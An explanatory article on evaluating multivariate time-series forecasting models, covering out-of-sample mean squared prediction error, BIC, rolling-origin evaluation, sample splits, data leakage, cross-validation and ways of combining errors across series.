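# Comparing multivariate forecasting models by out-of-sample error, with BIC as a second check

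## What does it mean for one model to forecast a group of series better than another?

Multivariate forecasting is the prediction of several quantities recorded together over time, such as a country's quarterly investment, income and consumption. Statisticians and econometricians usually choose among models for this task by comparing their forecasts with outcomes. They estimate each model on past data, forecast later observations not used in estimation, and average the squared errors to get the mean squared prediction error (MSPE). Many also compute an information criterion, which scores how well a model fits all the data, with a penalty for the number of parameters. Such comparisons are routine in macroeconomics. According to Clark and McCracken's *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* (2013), research on forecasting several series together has almost always compared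 its results with a benchmark model, typically a simple one that handles one series at a time.

### Errors on several series at once

Let $y_t$ be the values of the $k$ series in period $t$. The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use, and the horizon $h$ is the number of periods between that origin and the date forecast. Clark and McCracken, for example, use 262 quarterly observations, from the start of 1947 to the second quarter of 2012, to forecast four quarters ahead. Their first origin is the end of 1979, with 132 observations available for estimation. The origin then moves forward one quarter at a time to the second quarter of 2011, the last date for which the data include the outcome four quarters later. This gives 127 forecasts, and therefore 127 errors, for each series.

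With several series, the error at each origin is a vector, and its average square is a matrix:

$$e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - \hat y_{t+h}, \qquad \text{MSPE}(h) = E\left[e_{t+h}\,e_{t+h}'\right].$$

The diagonal entries of the matrix are the MSPEs of the individual series. The off-diagonal entries measure how much the errors on different series move together, for instance whether quarters with over-optimistic investment forecasts also tend to have over-optimistic consumption forecasts.

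The diagonal entries can differ widely. Lütkepohl (2005), in *Estimation of Vector Autoregressive Processes*, fits a model to the quarterly growth of West German investment, disposable income and consumption from 1960 to 1978. His estimates of the one-quarter-ahead MSPE, in ten-thousandths, are 23.34 for investment, 1.505 for income and 0.978 for consumption. A typical error is therefore nearly five percentage points for investment and about one for consumption. Investment makes up 90 per cent of the unweighted sum of the three MSPEs.

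With several series, one model can be more accurate on consumption and less accurate on investment. A model is indisputably better only if it has the lower MSPE for every weighted combination of the series, which is a demanding condition. Otherwise, someone has to choose weights. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, write forecast loss as $e'We$, where the matrix $W$ holds the weight on each series. Given $W$ and $h$, the better model is the one with the lower expected loss. An average over 127 origins only estimates that expectation. Diebold (2012) observes in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that even if two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, one must have the lower average loss in any particular sample, which is why forecasters apply tests of equal accuracy to such gaps.

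### Separate autoregressions and the VAR

The simplest serious way to forecast a group of series is to ignore that it is a group. A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), predicts each series from a constant and its own previous value. A vector autoregression (VAR) lets each series depend on recent values of all of them. With $p$ lags it reads

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + u_t,$$

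where $c$ holds $k$ constants, each $A_i$ is a $k \times k$ table of coefficients and $u_t$ is a vector of unpredictable shocks. Forecasters usually estimate it one equation at a time by ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

The reason to use a VAR is that it can model feedback between the series. *Vector autoregressions*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, gives the example of Australia during the financial crisis. The government's stimulus of December 2008 included cash payments to households, retailers reported strong sales, and incomes rose in turn. Separate autoregressions for income and spending can't model the effect of either one on the other.

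Adding series to a VAR increases the number of coefficients to estimate. With $k$ series and $p$ lags, each equation has a constant and $p$ lags of every series, or $kp + 1$ coefficients, so the $k$ equations have $k(kp+1)$ in total. Five series with three lags need 80 coefficients. Because the number grows with the square of $k$, *Vector Autoregressions*, a chapter in an econometrics textbook, warns that adding unrelated variables lowers forecast accuracy.

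Take an illustrative case. A forecaster has three quarterly series, say the growth of investment, income and consumption, and 200 usable observations of each, after setting aside the four starting quarters that the longest model needs. There are three candidate models:

- Separate AR(1)s have a constant and one lag in each of three equations, so 6 coefficients.
- A VAR(1) has $3(3 \cdot 1 + 1) = 12$.
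- A VAR(4) has $3(3 \cdot 4 + 1) = 39$.

These models are nested, meaning that each smaller one is a larger one with some coefficients fixed at zero. The separate AR(1)s are the VAR(1) with its 6 cross-series coefficients set to zero, and the VAR(1) is the VAR(4) with the 27 coefficients on lags two to four set to zero.

### Where the error comes from

Let $m_t$ be the best possible forecast anyone could make at the origin from the past of all three series. Let $f_t(\theta^*)$ be the forecast that a given model would produce with its best coefficients, the ones it would reach with endless data, and $f_t(\hat\theta)$ the forecast it produces with the coefficients estimated from the sample at hand. Then the error splits exactly:

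$$y_{t+h} - f_t(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{[y_{t+h} - m_t]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{[m_t - f_t(\theta^*)]}_{\text{wrong model}} + \underbrace{[f_t(\theta^*) - f_t(\hat\theta)]}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

Noise comes from shocks that arrive after the forecast origin. No model of the three series can remove it, though a fourth series might predict some of it. Error from a wrong model remains however much data there is. Separate autoregressions have this error whenever last quarter's income helps to predict consumption. Estimation error arises because 200 quarters are too few to determine the coefficients exactly. *To Explain or to Predict?*, a general discussion of statistical modelling from 2011, divides prediction error in the same way.

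The mean squares of the three parts add up approximately to the MSPE. The noise is uncorrelated with the other two parts because it arises after the forecast origin, while they depend only on data up to the origin. For a one-step forecast from a linear model fitted by least squares, the cross term between those two parts is close to zero in a long sample.

For a VAR whose form is correct, Lütkepohl derives the size of the estimation part. If $\Sigma_u$ is the covariance matrix of the shocks and $T$ the number of observations, the one-step MSPE matrix is approximately

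$$\frac{T + kp + 1}{T}\,\Sigma_u.$$

Noise contributes $\Sigma_u$ to the forecast error covariance, and estimating the coefficients adds a fraction of $\Sigma_u$ equal to the number of coefficients per equation divided by the sample size. In one worked example, with three series, eight lags and 52 quarters, the total is 1.48 times $\Sigma_u$, so estimation alone increases the error variance by nearly half. In the case with 200 quarters, the factors are much smaller: 1.02 for the VAR(1), 1.065 for the VAR(4), and 1.01 for the separate AR(1)s if those models are correct.

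The formula is a large-sample approximation, and Lütkepohl checks it by simulation. He generates 1,000 samples of 30 observations each from a known two-series VAR(2) and builds forecast intervals that should contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time. Intervals that ignore estimation error contain it about 90 per cent of the time, and corrected intervals roughly 93 per cent. With 100 observations, little correction is needed.

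### Why the better fit can be the worse forecast

A model always fits the estimation sample at least as well as a smaller model nested within it. Least squares searches over all values of the VAR(4)'s 39 coefficients, and setting the 27 extra coefficients to zero gives a VAR(1). The smallest sum of squares it finds therefore cannot be higher than the VAR(1)'s. In practice it is lower, because some of the 27 coefficients will fit chance patterns in the shocks of those particular 200 quarters.

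*A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models* (Hansen, 2010) uses a very simple model to show how that gain becomes a loss on new data. Suppose we draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance one, and estimate $\mu$ by the sample average $\bar x$. The sample's sum of squares is lower around $\bar x$ than around $\mu$ by $n(\bar x - \mu)^2$, which is 1 on average. If we then draw $n$ new numbers and keep the old $\bar x$, their sum of squares is higher around $\bar x$ than around $\mu$ by the same $n(\bar x - \mu)^2$, on average over the new draws. With $k$ parameters, the average gain in the sample and the average loss outside it are both $k$ (here $k$ counts parameters, not series).

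Suppose, then, that the three series in the illustrative case really do follow separate AR(1)s, so that every further coefficient is superfluous. Lütkepohl's factor gives the expected one-step MSPE, and its mirror image, with the coefficients per equation subtracted instead of added, gives the expected mean squared residual in the estimation sample. Both are relative to the variance of the shocks:

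| Model | Coefficients | Mean squared residual, estimation sample | One-step MSPE, later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AR(1)s | 6 | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| VAR(1) | 12 | 0.980 | 1.020 |
| VAR(4) | 39 | 0.935 | 1.065 |

Ranking the models by fit would put them in exactly the wrong order. The larger model overfits, meaning that some of what it has captured from one stretch of history is noise that does not recur.

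The table is the worst case for the VAR(4), though. If the extra lags matter, the larger model reduces the error from omitting them but adds estimation error, so its forecasts improve only if the reduction is larger. Going from separate AR(1)s to the VAR(1) adds two coefficients per equation, so the reduction must exceed roughly 2/200, or 1 per cent, of the shock variance. Going from the VAR(1) to the VAR(4) adds nine, so the reduction must exceed roughly 4.5 per cent. With 50 quarters instead of 200, that threshold would be 18 per cent, and with 1,000 it would be 0.9 per cent.

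Income could therefore have a real effect on consumption, worth half a per cent of the shock variance, and the forecaster with 200 quarters of data would still do better on average with the wrong model that leaves it out. *To Explain or to Predict?* makes the same point about prediction in general. Hansen and Timmermann's *Comment* (2015) applies it to model comparisons, arguing that a larger model has to be better by enough to offset its estimation error, so a win on later data is more impressive than a win on the data it was fitted to.

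Which model is more accurate therefore depends on which kind of accuracy is meant. Clark and McCracken distinguish accuracy in population, with the true coefficients known, from accuracy in the finite sample, with estimated ones. The VAR(4) contains the VAR(1), so in population it can never do worse at one step ahead, but in a sample of 200 it easily can. Population accuracy matters to an economist who wants to know whether income carries any information about future consumption, while finite-sample accuracy matters to someone who has to publish a forecast next week.

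More data does not necessarily make the choice easier. González-Casasús and Schorfheide study cases where the smaller model's flaw shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the sample size $T$ grows. The square of the flaw then falls as fast as the estimation error, so neither comes to dominate, and even a large sample cannot give a precise estimate of the flaw. If the flaw were of fixed size, it would eventually decide the comparison as estimation error shrank. The shrinking flaw is a mathematical device, but it seems a fair description of the problem a forecaster faces when choosing between lag lengths with a few decades of data. They also find that shrinkage, which pulls estimated coefficients towards preset values to steady them, narrows the gaps between lag lengths. Rankings with and without shrinkage can therefore differ considerably, so a comparison strictly ranks each model together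 with the method used to estimate it.

### Two yardsticks

Forecasters cannot observe expected loss, so they commonly use two substitutes. Held-out error is the MSPE, or another average loss, on data after the estimation sample. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how well the model fits the whole sample, with a penalty for each parameter; lower is better. Both guard against overfitting, but they can disagree. In OTexts' example with American consumption and income, a VAR with five lags fits better than a VAR with one, as it must. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit for which higher is better, is −373 against −408. BIC still favours the single lag, 869 to 883. But the one-lag model's residuals for consumption are correlated over time, so it misses some predictable movement. Only later data can show directly whether the benefit of using that movement would outweigh the estimation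 error from sixteen more coefficients.

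## How should the data be split and the forecasts produced?

The cleanest way to compare forecasting models is to estimate them today, publish their forecasts and check them against what happens, but collecting 80 outcomes for three quarterly series would take twenty years. Forecasters therefore treat a date within the 200 quarters they already have as today and forecast from there. Econometricians call this pseudo out-of-sample forecasting because the forecaster already has the later data. Most mistakes in such comparisons come from letting those data influence the forecasts.

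### The rolling-origin procedure

Suppose the forecaster cares about horizons of up to eight quarters and puts the first origin at quarter 120.

1. Before computing any errors, fix the candidate models, the longest horizon, the first origin and the estimation scheme, which determines the past quarters that each estimation uses.
2. Set the origin $t$ to 120.
3. Estimate every model on data up to quarter $t$ and nothing later.
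4. With each model, forecast all three series for quarters $t+1$ to $t+8$, stopping at quarter 200.
5. Subtract the forecasts from the outcomes and store each error under its model, series, horizon and origin.
6. Move the origin forward one quarter and return to step 3. Stop after origin 199.
7. For each model, series and horizon, average the squared errors.

Step 3 sometimes fails, and step 4 allows either iterated forecasts, which feed earlier forecasts back into the model, or direct ones, which use a separate regression for each horizon. Both matters need rules of their own. With $T$ quarters and a first origin at $R$, the average in step 7 for series $i$ is

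$$\widehat{\text{MSPE}}_i(h) = \frac{1}{T-R-h+1}\sum_{t=R}^{T-h} e_{i,t+h}^2 .$$

At $h=1$ the origins run from quarter 120 to quarter 199, which gives 80 forecasts. At $h=8$ the last usable origin is quarter 192, because its outcome falls in quarter 200, so there are 200 − 120 − 8 + 1 = 73 forecasts. Each model has 612 errors per series over the eight horizons.

The averages at different horizons therefore cover slightly different quarters. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, shows how to use the same origins at every horizon or keep every available forecast, using a series of 25 observations. Starting at observation 15 and stopping at 22 gives eight forecasts at each of three horizons. Starting at 17 and continuing to the end of the series gives eight, seven and six, which makes sense when data are scarce. In the 200-quarter case, stopping at origin 192 would give 73 errors at every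 horizon but lose seven one-quarter-ahead errors. With either choice, the comparison is fair if every model uses the same origins.

Forecasting from a single origin takes much less computation, but it gives only one error per series and horizon, so one outlier or level shift can make a poor model look good. Keeping the date of each error also helps. Hansen and Timmermann point out that the sequence of errors can reveal the periods in which a method works or fails.

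### Fixed, expanding and rolling estimation

Forecasters use three main schemes for step 3. The fixed scheme estimates the coefficients once, on quarters 1 to 120, and keeps them. At origin 150, its forecasts still start from the actual values in quarter 150. The expanding scheme, also called recursive, re-estimates the coefficients at each origin on all the data up to that point. The rolling scheme re-estimates them on a window of constant length, dropping the oldest quarter each time it adds a new one.

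If the true coefficients never change, Lütkepohl's approximation gives the cost of estimation error under each scheme. For the VAR(4), with its 13 coefficients per equation, the average addition to the one-quarter-ahead MSPE, as a share of the shock variance, is:

| Scheme | Quarters used at origin $t$ | Estimations per model | Added by estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 to 120 | 1 | 10.8% |
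| Expanding | 1 to $t$ | 80 | 8.3% |
| Rolling | $t-119$ to $t$ | 80 | 10.8% |

When the coefficients are stable, the expanding scheme is the obvious choice. Hansen and Timmermann (2012) adopt it in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* because it uses the data most efficiently. Most practitioners also favour it, especially for short series, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025).

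A rolling window can forecast better than an expanding one when coefficients drift or jump. Suppose the simplest model forecasts a series by its past average, and the true mean shifts by $\delta$ after quarter 150. At quarter 180 the expanding average still misses five sixths of the shift, while a 40-quarter rolling average misses a quarter of it. The rolling average has a larger estimation variance, 1/40 of the shock variance against 1/180, but it forecasts better once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.18 of the shock's standard deviation. The same window would suit a VAR(4) much less well, since estimating 13 coefficients from 40 quarters adds roughly a third to the error variance. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, study one way of using the data to choose the window.

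The fixed scheme depends most on stable coefficients, because by origin 199 its estimates are 79 quarters old. Its advantage is speed, which matters little here because least squares can estimate a VAR 80 times almost instantly. A neural network, however, may take hours per estimation. Staněk (2021), in *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity*, treats the fixed and rolling schemes as two ends of a range, with re-estimation every $v$ periods in between. Re-estimating once a year would cut the 80 estimations to 20.

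The evaluation design can affect how models rank. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts of airborne particles. On a single static split, XGBoost, a machine-learning method built from decision trees, beat a no-change forecast at every horizon up to seven days. When the forecast origin moved forward month by month, SARIMA, a classical seasonal model, beat XGBoost at every horizon. This is one case study, and such reversals are hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a larger study of the same pollutant, the static models' data ended about 637 days before the evaluation began at the median European station, while the rolling design refitted its models on data up to each origin. A gap between the two designs therefore partly reflects the age of the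 coefficients.

### Where the split should fall

A later first forecast origin leaves more observations for estimation but fewer errors to average. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, report that researchers quite often use at least two thirds of the sample for the first estimation, usually without giving a reason. They also cite a finding that it typically takes more than 100 held-out observations, or 25 years of quarterly data, to show that one model is significantly better than another.

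Hansen and Timmermann work out what the split does to a formal test in the case of nested linear regressions with expanding estimation. Their simplest example compares a forecast of zero with a forecast equal to the past average. The test statistic is the sum of the zero forecast's squared errors minus the sum of the average's squared errors, divided by the shock variance. Let $\rho$ be the share of the sample before the first origin. If the true mean is zero, the statistic behaves in large samples like

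$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2\right) + \log\rho,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The first term averages zero, and $\log\rho$ is the price of estimating a useless parameter. For a first origin at 120 out of 200 it is −0.51, or about half of one quarter's shock variance over the whole evaluation period.

If the true mean is not zero, the signal the test can detect is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the share of the sample before the evaluation starts. That factor is 0.95 when the evaluation starts after 10 per cent of the sample, 0.63 after 60 per cent and 0.32 after 90 per cent. A further random term also affects the test, but the authors' calculations show that its power, the probability of detecting a real improvement, still falls steadily as the split moves later. They conclude that the evaluation should start early, whereas a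 standard textbook they quote advises picking a date near the end of the sample.

Their result concerns accuracy in population, but the choice of next quarter's model depends on accuracy with coefficients estimated from all 200 quarters. An early split is a drawback here because many of the forecasts use coefficients estimated from much shorter samples. If the three series again follow separate AR(1)s, estimation error with all 200 quarters raises the VAR(4)'s MSPE above that of the AR(1)s by 5.5 per cent of the shock variance. Averaged over the evaluation period, the gap is about 6.2 per cent with a first origin at 160, 7.0 per cent at 120 and 11 per cent at 40, where the approximation is rough. A raw MSPE ranking with a very early split therefore favours small models more than it should. Starting at 120 seems a reasonable compromise for this sample, though not the only one.

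Brooks and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing where to split the data. They start forecasting as soon as the largest model has enough data, and weight each squared error in inverse proportion to the variance that estimation theory predicts for it. Early errors therefore get less weight, whereas the two-thirds convention leaves them out. In simulations with small samples, this method picked the correct model considerably more often than the usual equal weighting. They do not prove that the weights are optimal, and they study only one-step-ahead forecasts.

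Staněk uses a model's residuals to reduce the noise in its held-out errors. An unusually turbulent evaluation period raises the held-out errors, and it also raises the residuals of any version of the model estimated on those same quarters, so the residuals help show how much of the held-out error was due to chance. Staněk adds them to the error estimate with positive and negative weights that sum to zero. This removes some of the noise without bias if the series are stationary (their statistical behaviour does not change over time). On 100,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, many of them not stationary, his estimates of forecast loss had a mean squared error more than 10 per cent below that of the conventional estimates.

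### Trying several splits

No rule fixes the split, so a researcher can try several and report the one that most favours the new model. Hansen and Timmermann calculate how often this produces a false finding. A test at the 5 per cent level should find a non-existent improvement one time in twenty. If the researcher tries every split between 10 and 90 per cent of the sample and keeps the best result, the rate rises to 15 per cent with one superfluous regressor and nearly 22 per cent with five. False findings tend to come from late splits, where the evaluation sample is short. Even a search confined to splits between 80 and 90 per cent produces them more than 10 per cent of the time. This can happen without cheating, because many researchers can together search the splits even if each tries only one.

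Their correction starts from the p-value at each split, which is the probability of an improvement at least as large as the one observed if the extra variables were useless. For a true 5 per cent significance level, the smallest p-value across the splits must be below 1.3 per cent with one extra regressor and 1.1 per cent with two.

They apply this to monthly American stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The first predictor is the default spread, the gap in yield between lower- and higher-rated corporate bonds. Evaluations that start between the early 1950s and the early 1970s give p-values below 5 to 10 per cent, but those that start earlier or later give no evidence that the spread predicts returns. The smallest p-value is 3.4 per cent, which rises to more than 10 per cent after the correction. The smallest p-value for the dividend yield is below 0.1 per cent, and it remains significant after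 the correction.

Researchers may also be tempted to try several rolling-window lengths and report the most favourable result. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists exchange-rate studies with windows ranging from 93 months (under 8 years) to 104 quarters (26 years). In its simulations with 200 observations, searching all windows from 30 to 170 raised the false-positive rate of tests at the 5 per cent level to between 17.5 and 25 per cent, depending on the test. Searching only five windows still raised it above 13 per cent.

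One proposal is to compute the test statistic for every window length between 15 and 85 per cent of the sample and use either the largest absolute value or the average of the absolute values. For two models that are not nested, the largest must exceed 2.75 and the average must exceed 1.74, compared with 1.96 for a single window chosen in advance. Testing many windows also protects against choosing one that misses an improvement present in only part of the sample. When this method was applied to exchange-rate data, the economic models tended to beat the forecast of no change at short windows, and the evidence for them was stronger than at the 120-month window used in earlier work.

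For a plain ranking, researchers should fix the split and the window before looking at any errors, then report whether the order changes under a few alternatives. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) similarly recommends that competition organisers state their objectives and hypotheses before the contest starts.

### How later data leak into the forecasts

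A forecast from origin 120 should use only what a forecaster could have known then. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns of leaks through smoothing, decomposition and normalisation, which people tend to apply to the whole series at the start. For example, a centred five-quarter moving average at quarter 120 uses data from quarters 121 and 122. Standardising can leak future data less obviously. Suppose a series moves permanently to a higher level in quarter 150, and the forecaster subtracts the full-sample mean. The values up to quarter 120 then tend to be below zero, and a method that shrinks its constants towards zero will predict a rise that nobody could have foreseen.

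This leak does not affect the forecasts of a VAR estimated by ordinary least squares with a constant in each equation. Shifting and rescaling the series by constants changes the VAR's coefficients, but its forecasts are the same once converted back to the original units. The leak can change the forecasts of shrinkage methods and neural networks, so it can favour them over the plain VAR.

Choosing lags on the full sample is the same kind of leak. If a forecaster runs BIC over all 200 quarters and enters only the winning lag length in the comparison, the last 80 quarters are used both to choose the model and to test it. Tuning on the test period is worse, because it directly favors settings that did well there by luck. An example is trying twenty degrees of shrinkage and reporting the one with the lowest held-out error.

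One remedy is to repeat the whole selection at every origin, using only the data up to it. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) does something close to this. Its illustrated design has twelve expanding estimation samples, each followed by a twelve-week validation block, and preprocessing, predictor construction and tuning use only data from before the block. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends another remedy, which is to make every choice in an earlier development period and then freeze it. In the illustrative case, the development origins could run from 80 to 119. However, an eight-quarter forecast from origin 119 has its outcome in quarter 127, inside the final evaluation period, so the forecaster should score only outcomes up to quarter 120.

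Statistical offices revise economic data, so the figure for 2008 growth in today's database may differ from the one a forecaster saw in early 2009. The first figure also came out only weeks after the quarter ended. Real-time data sets solve both problems by keeping vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on past dates. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* describes a procedure in which the forecaster uses the vintages to rebuild the information available at each origin, makes the forecast, and scores it only against a release fixed in advance, such as the one published a set time after the quarter. If that release does not yet exist for the most recent quarters, the forecaster should leave them unscored instead of filling in the latest download. A comparison that uses today's data throughout can still rank models, but it may favour one that relies on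 a heavily revised series.

Giving models different forecast origins invalidates a comparison even when no future data leaks into the forecasts. Suppose one model starts later or skips a quarter, and so misses a quarter in which errors were ten times their usual size. That quarter contributes 100 times the usual squared error, which makes the MSPE over 80 quarters about 2.2 times what it would be otherwise. The model that missed it would appear more than twice as accurate as an equally good model that included it. A comparison should score all models on the same origins and outcomes, and report any it excludes.

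An outcome cannot leak into a forecast made before it happens. Some forecasting competitions score forecasts of the future, while others hide data that already exist. If there is time to wait for the outcomes, *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* suggests timestamping the forecasts and a digital fingerprint of them before the outcomes appear.

### When cross-validation works

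The rolling-origin procedure never scores the first 120 quarters. The standard tool for data without a time order, K-fold cross-validation, does score every observation. It divides the observations into, say, ten groups, estimates the model on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until it has predicted each group once. With time series, this means predicting some quarters from later ones.

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated over time. In an autoregression, each row of data holds one quarter's outcome and its lagged values. The lags leave only that quarter's shock unexplained, and if shocks are uncorrelated, the other rows should contain little information about it.

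The condition fails for models that are too small. OTexts' one-lag model of American consumption and income would not meet it, because its consumption residuals were correlated over time. A comparison of lag lengths usually includes such models, so checking the residuals is essential. For a single series, Caceres and Hyndman's R function *CVar* combines K-fold cross-validation with a Ljung–Box test, a standard check for leftover correlation.

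Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough in small samples. Let $\mu_i$ be the best possible forecast for row $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ its shock, and $\tilde\mu_i$ the forecast from a model estimated without that row. The expected squared error is then

$$E\left[(\mu_i + \varepsilon_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + E\left[(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2\right] - 2E\left[\tilde\mu_i\varepsilon_i\right].$$

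The first term is the same for every model and the second is what the comparison is meant to measure, so the ranking is reliable if the last term is zero. In an AR(1), however, the outcome in row $i$ is also the lagged value in row $i+1$, which stays in the estimation sample. The estimated coefficient therefore depends on $\varepsilon_i$, and the last term is generally not zero. It can differ between models and change their ranking. The bias disappears as the sample grows, and Lusompa suggests leaving out whole blocks of neighbouring observations as a possible improvement in small samples. The note proves that the bias exists but does not measure its size in typical data.

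Cross-validation has a separate problem at horizons beyond one quarter. Eight-quarter-ahead errors from neighbouring origins share most of the same shocks, so they are correlated even when the model is correct. A direct eight-quarter regression therefore violates the condition that Bergmeir and colleagues require. This makes cross-validation best suited to choosing lag lengths for one-quarter-ahead forecasts from short, stable series. The rolling origin is safer for ranking models at every horizon up to eight quarters.

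## How can errors on many series be combined into one comparison?

The rolling-origin procedure leaves the forecaster with an MSPE for every model, series and horizon. Averaging over horizons has complications of its own, so take a single horizon and three series, with these results:

| | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90 |

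B's MSPE is 20 per cent higher on the first two series and 10 per cent lower on the third. Either model can rank first, depending on how the forecaster combines the three numbers.

### Adding the errors up

The simplest method is to add the MSPEs. Econometricians call this sum the trace, because the MSPEs are the diagonal entries of the MSPE matrix. The trace is 105 for A and 96 for B, so B ranks first. B's advantage of 10 on the third series outweighs its total disadvantage of 1 on the other two.

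If the third series is restated from billions of dollars to tens of billions, each error on it becomes a tenth as large and its MSPE a hundredth as large. A's sum is then 6.0 and B's is 6.9, so A wins even though the forecasts haven't changed. When series have no common unit, the sum has no meaning. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, give the example of averaging errors on sales with errors on precipitation.

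One series can dominate the sum even when all the series share a unit, as investment did among Lütkepohl's three West German growth rates. In the example above, the third series supplies 95 per cent of A's total. Forecasters usually combine series to base a ranking on more evidence, but a ranking by this sum depends almost entirely on one series, including any luck the models had with it.

Forecasters were slow to worry about this. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, cite an early-1980s survey that asked 145 forecasting experts which error measure they preferred for drawing general conclusions about methods. Practitioners most often chose the root mean squared error, the square root of the MSPE, even though it depends on the units of the series.

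### Weights and scales

The loss $e'We$, with its matrix of weights $W$, gives each series its own importance. With $S$ for the MSPE matrix and $s_i$ for its diagonal entries, the expected loss is a weighted trace:

$$E[e'We] = \text{trace}(WS),$$

which is simply $\sum_i w_i s_i$ when $W$ has nothing off the diagonal. Off-diagonal weights matter to someone who needs a combination of the series. A trade ministry might care only about exports minus imports, so its loss is $(e_x - e_m)^2 = e_x^2 + e_m^2 - 2e_x e_m$. The matrix $W$ then has ones on the diagonal and minus ones off it. A model can do well on this loss with large errors on both exports and imports, provided the two errors tend to move together.

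If nobody knows what the weights should be, a common choice is to divide each MSPE by the variance of that series in the training sample. Suppose those variances are 2, 8 and 125. A's scaled MSPEs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.60. B's are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.72, which average 0.64, so A wins. If the third series had been calmer in the training years, with a variance of 40, the averages would be 1.17 for A and 1.15 for B, and B would win. Scaling removes the units, but a series that becomes more volatile after the training sample ends can still dominate the average.

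Variance is also a poor scale for a series with a trend. A series that rises by exactly one unit a quarter has a variance of about 1,200 over 120 quarters, and the variance would be larger over a longer history. Its mean squared change from one quarter to the next is 1 however long the history is. Dividing by that quantity gives

$$\text{scaled MSPE}_i = \frac{s_i}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_{i,t}-y_{i,t-1})^2},$$

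where $n$ is the length of the training sample. The denominator is the average squared error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the version with absolute errors, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), as the standard measure for comparisons across series. Both versions become unreliable when the series barely moved during the training sample, because the denominator is then close to zero.

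### Ratios and determinants

Another approach is to divide one model's MSPE by the other's, series by series, and take the geometric mean of the $k$ ratios:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{s_i^B}{s_i^A}\right)^{1/k} = (1.2 \times 1.2 \times 0.9)^{1/3} \approx 1.09.$$

By this measure B is about 9 per cent worse, so A wins. The units cancel within each ratio.

Taking an arithmetic mean of the ratios would be a mistake because it can make each of two models appear worse than the other. Suppose one model has twice the other's MSPE on one series and half of it on another. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25 whichever model is in the denominator, so each model appears 25 per cent worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1, so neither appears better. For the same reason, geometric means of several models' ratios to a common benchmark rank the models the same way whichever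 benchmark the forecaster chooses. Armstrong and Collopy compared error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series. For calibrating a model on a set of series, they recommended a related measure, the geometric mean of absolute errors relative to those of a no-change forecast.

The weakness of the geometric mean is that it gives equal proportional differences equal weight, however trivial the errors. For example, if a central bank holds a short-term interest rate almost constant, two models might forecast it with MSPEs of 0.0001 and 0.0004, a difference too small to matter. But in a group of three series, if the models do equally well on the other two, that ratio of 4 makes the second model look 59 per cent worse overall.

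The log-determinant of the MSPE matrix also takes account of how errors on different series move together. It splits into two parts,

$$\log|S| = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log s_i + \log|R|,$$

where $R$ is the matrix of correlations between the errors (for errors that average zero). If the errors are uncorrelated, $|R|$ is 1 and the second part vanishes. The difference between the two models' log-determinants is then the sum of the logs of the MSPE ratios, which is $k \log G$, so the log-determinant and the geometric mean must pick the same winner. In the example, the log-determinants are 5.99 for A and 6.25 for B, and the gap of 0.26 is three times the log of 1.09. A change of units adds the same constant to both models, so it can't affect the ranking.

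The measures can disagree when errors are correlated. Suppose B's errors on the first two series have a correlation of 0.6, while A's are uncorrelated. B's log-determinant then falls to 5.80, below A's, although none of B's MSPEs has changed. When B's forecast of the first series is too high, its forecast of the second usually is too, so B forecasts some combinations of the two quite accurately. For the second series minus twice the first, B's MSPE is 3.84 and A's is 8. For the second plus twice the first, B's is 15.36 and A's is 8. B's lower determinant therefore doesn't help a forecaster who has no use for the difference.

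Park, in *Forecast Evaluation for Multivariate Time-Series Models*, used the log-determinant to compare forecasts of four monthly series on the American cattle market: beef production, the number of cattle being fattened and two prices. Adding the MSPEs of these series would not have made sense. Park estimated a Bayesian VAR (a VAR with shrinkage) on data up to the end of 1981, tried a grid of shrinkage settings and kept the one with the lowest log-determinant for forecasts of 1982 to 1984. The final comparison with other models used data from 1985 to 1987, which had not been used for tuning.

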